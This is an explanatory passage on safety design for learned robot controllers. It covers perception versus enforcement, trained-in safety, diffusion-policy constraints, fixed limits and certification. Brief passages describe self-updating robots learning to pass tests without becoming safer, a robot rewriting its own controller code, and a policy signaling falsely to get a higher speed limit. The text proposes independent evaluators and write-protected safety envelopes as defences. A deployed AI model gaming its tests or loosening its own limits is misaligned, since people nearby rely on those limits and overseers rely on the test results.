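In 2025, Brunke and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, which interprets the scene to set safeguards on the robot's motion. Römer and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, cite it as an example of an added safety layer that uses control barrier functions. They add that such layers had so far handled only static constraints and could distort the policy's actions enough to reduce its success.

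Separating recognition from enforcement helps with certification. Once the system has identified a knife in the gripper, a conventional program can check the angle of the blade. Recognising the knife is harder. If a vision system mistakes one knife in 1,000 for a spoon, the program will not check that knife's angle, however reliably it enforces the rule about blades.

One remedy is to treat every object as sharp and hot until the system has good evidence that it is neither. This is safer but could make a household robot very slow. A factory can avoid much of the problem by storing each tool in its own holder and using a conventional sensor to detect which holder is empty. The safety function then uses a list that people have checked, so the vision system does not have to identify the tool.

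### Safety trained into the policy

Developers can also make the policy itself safer by penalising dangerous actions during training, including careful behaviour in the demonstrations, or steering the policy towards safe actions while it generates a movement. This is attractive because the policy can learn precautions that nobody has written a formula for, such as turning a knife so that the handle faces the other person.

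Römer and colleagues found that, without the gate, every run of their policies trained only by imitation violated the safety rule at some point, including the runs that completed the task. The demonstrations did not teach the policies to obey that rule, so the result is weak evidence about policies that developers train specifically for safety.

The same paper reviews methods that build constraints into a diffusion policy. Some steer the generated movement towards safe regions but cannot guarantee that it stays there. Others repeatedly correct the movement during generation and can give some guarantees, but they need so much computation that researchers have mostly used them on simple systems or for planning in advance.

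Certifying a controller on trained-in safety alone would require either the test hours calculated earlier or a way to verify the network directly, and each new version would need fresh evidence. Zhou and colleagues propose that self-updating robots have an independent evaluator whose tests the update process cannot read, train on or change. This would make it harder for a robot to learn to pass the tests without becoming safer, but the evaluator would still need enough realistic tests to find rare failures.

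The framework also passes each proposed action through a safety and control stage before the robot carries it out. But the robot may update some of its own controller code, so a manufacturer that uses such a system should store the safety envelope where the update process cannot write to it.

### Which approaches fit together

Most of these methods can work together if the learned components are only allowed to tighten the fixed limits. A trained policy can avoid dangerous actions, a camera system can slow the robot early, and an adaptive gate can widen the margin after an error. If all three fail, the limits that engineers assessed still constrain the robot.

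The approaches conflict when a learned component is allowed to relax a limit. If a forklift's scanner is muted whenever a neural network detects nobody, that network becomes part of the protection. The same is true of a learned component that adjusts a threshold with no fixed minimum. In both cases the manufacturer needs evidence for the learned component as strong as the evidence for the protection it replaces.

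Amit Goel of NVIDIA told the same reporter that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to exchange information often. A separate safety controller can allow this exchange. The controller can send the policy the reason it stopped the arm, and the policy can send a request for a lower speed limit. But if the policy can obtain a higher limit by signaling that the area is clear, the limit no longer protects people from the policy's mistakes.

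Fixed limits still leave some hazards uncovered. Suppose a household robot carries boiling water, and its vision system mistakes the full pot for an empty one. The limits still cap the robot's speed and force, but they do not keep the pot level. The manufacturer can exclude the task, prove that the vision system is reliable enough to perform a safety function, or require a pot with a locking lid, which is currently much easier to certify than the vision system.
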